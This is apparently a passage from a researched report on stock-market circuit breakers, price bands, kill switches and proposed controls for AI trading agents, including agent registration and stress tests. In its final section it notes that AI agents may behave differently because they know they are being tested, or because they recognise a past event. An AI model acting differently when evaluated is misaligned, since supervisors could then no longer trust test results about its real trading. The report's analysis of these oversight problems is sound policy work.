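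| Inside the agent | The agent's own data and instructions | A rule in its prompt or code | Seconds to minutes if a language model applies the rule | False data, and cases where the model ignores the rule |
| At the firm | All the firm's orders, positions and losses | A loss or position limit, or a person using the kill switch | Milliseconds if automatic | Other firms' orders |
| At the broker | Its customers' orders | An order over a price, size or credit limit | Milliseconds | Many small orders that add up |
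| At the exchange | Prices and orders in each share | A price far from its recent average | About 15 seconds for US shares | Slow falls |
| Across the market | A share index | A large fall in one day | About a second | Crashes in single shares, and markets outside the scheme |

A firm's own limit could have stopped Knight Capital's router, but such a limit doesn't cover the combined sales of hundreds of small accounts elsewhere. Those sales can trigger a price band, but only after they have moved the price.

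### Market-wide halts in the United States

US exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The current version dates from 2012 and compares the S&P 500 with its previous close.

| Fall since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

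If the index closes at 7,000, the next day's triggers are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 pm.

In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and FINRA reviewed these rules with advisers from large trading firms. When the index, which updates every second, crosses a trigger, a central data system alerts the exchanges, and they halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. In March 2020, staff at the futures exchange CME still stopped trading by hand, after waiting for an announcement on a conference call. They were about a minute late, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

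The exchanges have struggled to find the right triggers. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow, only 4.54%, set off the first halt. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the index reached a second trigger that closed the market for the day. The SEC's staff concluded that the triggers were much too low, since the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%, so the Dow's fall of about 9% in the Flash Crash of 2010 did not trigger a halt.

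### Price bands for single shares

A crash in one share barely moves the S&P 500, so US exchanges also limit each share's price separately. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, no exchange may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for larger companies and some funds, and 10% for most other shares. Shares that cost $3 or less have wider bands.

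If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $95. When the lowest asking price drops to $95, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares offered at $95, or the sellers cancel their offers, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause.

The band moves with the average, so it stops sudden falls better than slow ones. It moves only once the average has changed by at least 1%. If a share has been trading at $100 and starts to lose $1 a minute, the band stays where it is until the average has fallen to $99.

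| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Average over five minutes | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 5 | $95 | $97.50 | $93.11 |
| 10 | $90 | $92.50 | $88.55 |
| 20 | $80 | $82.50 | $78.49 |

After 20 minutes, the share has lost a fifth of its value without reaching the band. If it had lost $10 a minute, it would have hit the band at $95 within 30 seconds. A share falling steadily hits a 5% band only if it loses at least roughly 1.6% to 2% a minute. The moving average also helps explain why the pause never started in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes.

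### The morning of 24 August 2015

The first big test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the open after a sell-off in Asia. In a study for the SEC, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the SEC counted 1,278 halts in total. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, a slightly broader category than funds. They affected 327 products, which were halted more than three times each on average.

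Gerig and Murphy found that heavier trading and a drop in waiting orders both contributed to the pauses. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest drops in the number of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest.

Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards stopped nearly half of the shares that funds held from trading there at the open, so traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. These delays can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although those shares opened on time.

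A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said some pauses were too short for prices to settle, so trading stopped again soon after it resumed. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, also complained that exchanges had no common procedure for reopening a share. The exchanges later changed the rules so that a pause lasts until the main exchange has reopened the share, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017).

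### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index hit both triggers on 4 January, the rule's first day in use. It hit the second only seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. The index hit both triggers again on 7 January, ending the session after half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

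The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so once trading resumed at 5% down, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry. The US triggers of 1997 had the same weakness, and the Working Group's report says it may have added to the selling after the first halt. The current US triggers are at least six points apart, and only a 20% fall ends trading for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect new information.

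### The halts of March 2020

The current American rule came into use four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had started trading on their main exchange. After each of the four halts, every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes. The index then fell further each time, but its decline never reached 13%.

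The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its members were judging their own rules, though, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But people also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. This supports the main argument for a pause, that it gives buyers time to arrive.

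A trading pause can't remove the cause of a fall in prices, and the fall in March 2020 had a real cause. MIT Sloan reported that Chen questioned the need to pause a market so often during such a shock.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The prospect of a halt could also speed up a fall if traders sell early for fear that they won't be able to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues show that it can happen without panic, using a mathematical model of two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other.

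The optimists borrow to buy shares. This is safe only if they can sell when the price falls, and they can't sell during a halt, so they sell some shares to reduce their debt as the price nears the trigger. These sales push the price closer to the trigger. At the trigger, the optimists can't borrow at all, so the price depends only on what the pessimists will pay. In this model, a circuit breaker makes extreme daily price swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common. The model assumes that the market stays closed until the end of the trading period, so it fits China's 7% rule better than it fits a 15-minute pause.

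In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report that market data support their predictions. Other evidence is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But research by the WFE, the global trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Both findings could be true, because prices can fall faster when bids disappear, even if nobody is selling more.

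The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly on the grounds that the index kept falling after trading reopened. That is a weak argument, because the 7% halt can happen only once a day and traders have no reason to fear it afterwards. The index's fall on 11 March, which stopped at 6.07%, is better evidence. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, which left little trading before them to study.

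Individual Chinese shares also have daily price limits. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as shares approached their limits, especially the lower one. In contrast, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that a few shares were drawn towards their upper limits, and more strongly when a market-wide halt was close.

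The effect probably depends on how long traders expect to be unable to sell. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing the trigger on volatility instead of a fixed price, which weakened the effect in its model. AI agents could strengthen the effect if many owners told them never to get caught in a halt. Chen and colleagues also warn that using price records from before a circuit breaker existed can lead to underestimating how often trading will halt. Regulators could make the same mistake if they rely on records from before agents became common.

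### Markets with no common halt

The market-wide halts and five-minute pauses apply only during main US trading hours, from 9:30 am to 4 pm. Major exchanges were due to start trading 23 hours a day on weekdays from the night of 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of total trading between April and June, so a modest overnight sale could move prices a long way.

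The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the overnight rules. Between 9 pm and 4 am, most shares have a fixed price band that extends to 20% below the day's close or the last sale as of 7:45 pm, whichever is lower. If a share closed at $100 and fell to $90 by 7:45 pm, nobody could sell it for less than $72 that night. Trading does not pause when the price reaches the band's limit. The share's main exchange can halt trading, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the overnight session.

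A price band that doesn't pause trading can leave many sellers waiting. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a simulation that price limits and halts prevented price falls about equally well. But sell orders piled up at the price limit, and the limit worked less well if it moved before traders had cancelled those orders. The overnight band disappears at 4 am, so sellers who have waited all night, including any agents trading while their owners sleep, could then accept much lower prices.

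The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* calls for coordinated halts in shares and futures before the market opens. S&P 500 futures hit their overnight limit before three of the four market-wide halts in March 2020. CME has since widened that limit from 5% to 7%. After a daytime market-wide halt, it now reopens these futures five minutes before shares, which gives share traders a price to go by.

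Crypto exchanges never close and have no common halt, so nothing paused the forced sales of October 2025 on all of them at once. If one exchange paused alone, its customers could sell on the others, where there might not be enough bids. Traders with hedges on the paused exchange would be unable to adjust them. A common halt would require competing exchanges in many countries to agree, and each exchange could earn more fees by staying open.

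### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch stops new orders but doesn't undo earlier trades, and a half-finished set of trades can be riskier than none. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of shares from a client, and a program protects it against a fall in their price by selling futures in small batches. If a kill switch stops the program after $20 million, the bank has $30 million of shares with no protection. A 5% fall would then cost it $1.5 million.

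Many switches can also set each other off, even when each one works as designed and protects its owner. Suppose 20 market makers each place a twentieth of the bids for a share, and each has a switch that stops its program after a certain loss. A 2% fall stops four of them. With 80% of the bids left, each further sale moves the price 1.25 times as far. If the fall reaches 3% and stops six more, half of the bids are gone and each sale has twice its original effect.

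Firms could reduce this danger by choosing different loss limits and by matching the way a program stops to the work it does.

| System | What a full stop leaves behind | A gentler way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Household's agent selling shares | Unsold shares | Usually unnecessary |
| Market maker | Fewer bids for everyone | A simple backup program that bids lower and for smaller amounts |
| Hedging program | Unprotected holdings | Allow only orders that reduce the firm's risk |
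| Payment agent | Late payments, and payees short of money | Pass urgent payments to staff |

The gentler methods are harder to get right. A program whose record of its holdings is wrong may treat an order as reducing risk when the order adds risk. In a case like Knight's, where staff couldn't tell where the positions had come from, a full stop would be safer.

### A stop aimed at faulty AI models

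The best argument for the AI stop that Breeden suggested exploring in simulations is that it could halt one faulty model while other traders carry on. An ordinary circuit breaker also stops the bargain hunters whose buying might end a fall in prices. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, freezing only the agents' orders worked much better than pausing trading in the share.

The biggest difficulty is knowing which orders to stop, because orders on American exchanges don't show which AI model chose them. Even if they did, someone would have to decide within minutes whether the model was misreading the news or reacting to it correctly. A mistaken stop would prevent the model's users from selling shares that were falling for good reason. It would also block their purchases, and the agents may be the main buyers in some market falls.

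### Requiring different models

Regulators could instead limit how many agents run on the same model. Kohli's simulation suggests this would help most when one model misreads the news. In a simulated general sell-off, varying risk limits and trading times across agents helped much more.

But different models make many of the same mistakes. Judging by the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, replacing copies of one model with models from four developers would reduce the typical size of a large group's total error by only about a quarter, if each agent's own errors stayed the same size. A strict cap could also force some customers to use a worse model.

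### Slower matching and larger buffers

Exchanges could also slow trading down for everyone. In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a set time and then matches them at a single price. If it held ten auctions a second, being a millisecond faster would rarely matter. Market makers could then bid for more shares, because they would worry less about a faster trader taking an outdated bid. There is some evidence that auctions help in a crisis. In the futures market, the Flash Crash ended with a five-second pause and an auction, although we can't tell from a single event which of the two helped.

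Holding ten auctions a second would have little effect on agents that use language models, because they take seconds or minutes to decide. In the main crash Wang and Saxena describe, the sales arrived over about four minutes. An auction long enough to collect them all would also delay everyone else, including firms that need to hedge quickly, and the price would still fall if too few buyers had arrived.

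Larger margin buffers act earlier by reducing how much borrowers have to sell. In the thinner market of the earlier example, each forced sale was initially 1.35 times as large as the one before. If the leverage limit were 5 instead of 10 and total holdings stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.6 and the sales would shrink toward zero. Larger buffers work whatever software the borrower uses. But borrowing would cost more in calm times too, and some borrowers might move to less strict lenders. Buffers also can't stop agents that sell shares they own outright, like those in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

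### Registering agents and testing them together

A register of agents would make it more practical to stop only some of them. If each order were labelled with the model and version behind it, an exchange could see when most of the sales in a share came from one model. India's identifiers already let exchanges stop a single registered algorithm, but most retail customers' own programs would share a generic label.

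Labels are useful only if they are accurate, but a customer could easily connect an agent without declaring it, and suppliers often change their models. If other traders could see the labels, they might learn to predict a popular model's sales and sell first. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the labels confidential. Even accurate labels would identify agents only once they were trading, and would not show beforehand how those agents would react to a shock.

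System-wide stress tests could fill that gap. The Bank of England already runs exercises in several rounds, in which firms respond to a shock, learn what others did and respond again. A supervisor could give the same false headline to AI agents from many firms and count how many sell.

The results would hold only for the models and triggers tested. A supplier could soon release a new version, and the next crisis may involve news that the test left out. Agents may also behave differently because they are in a test, as Breeden warned, or because they recognise a past event, as Gemini did. Supervisors would need to invent new events, repeat the tests after major updates and compare the results with real trades, which would require knowing which trades came from agents.
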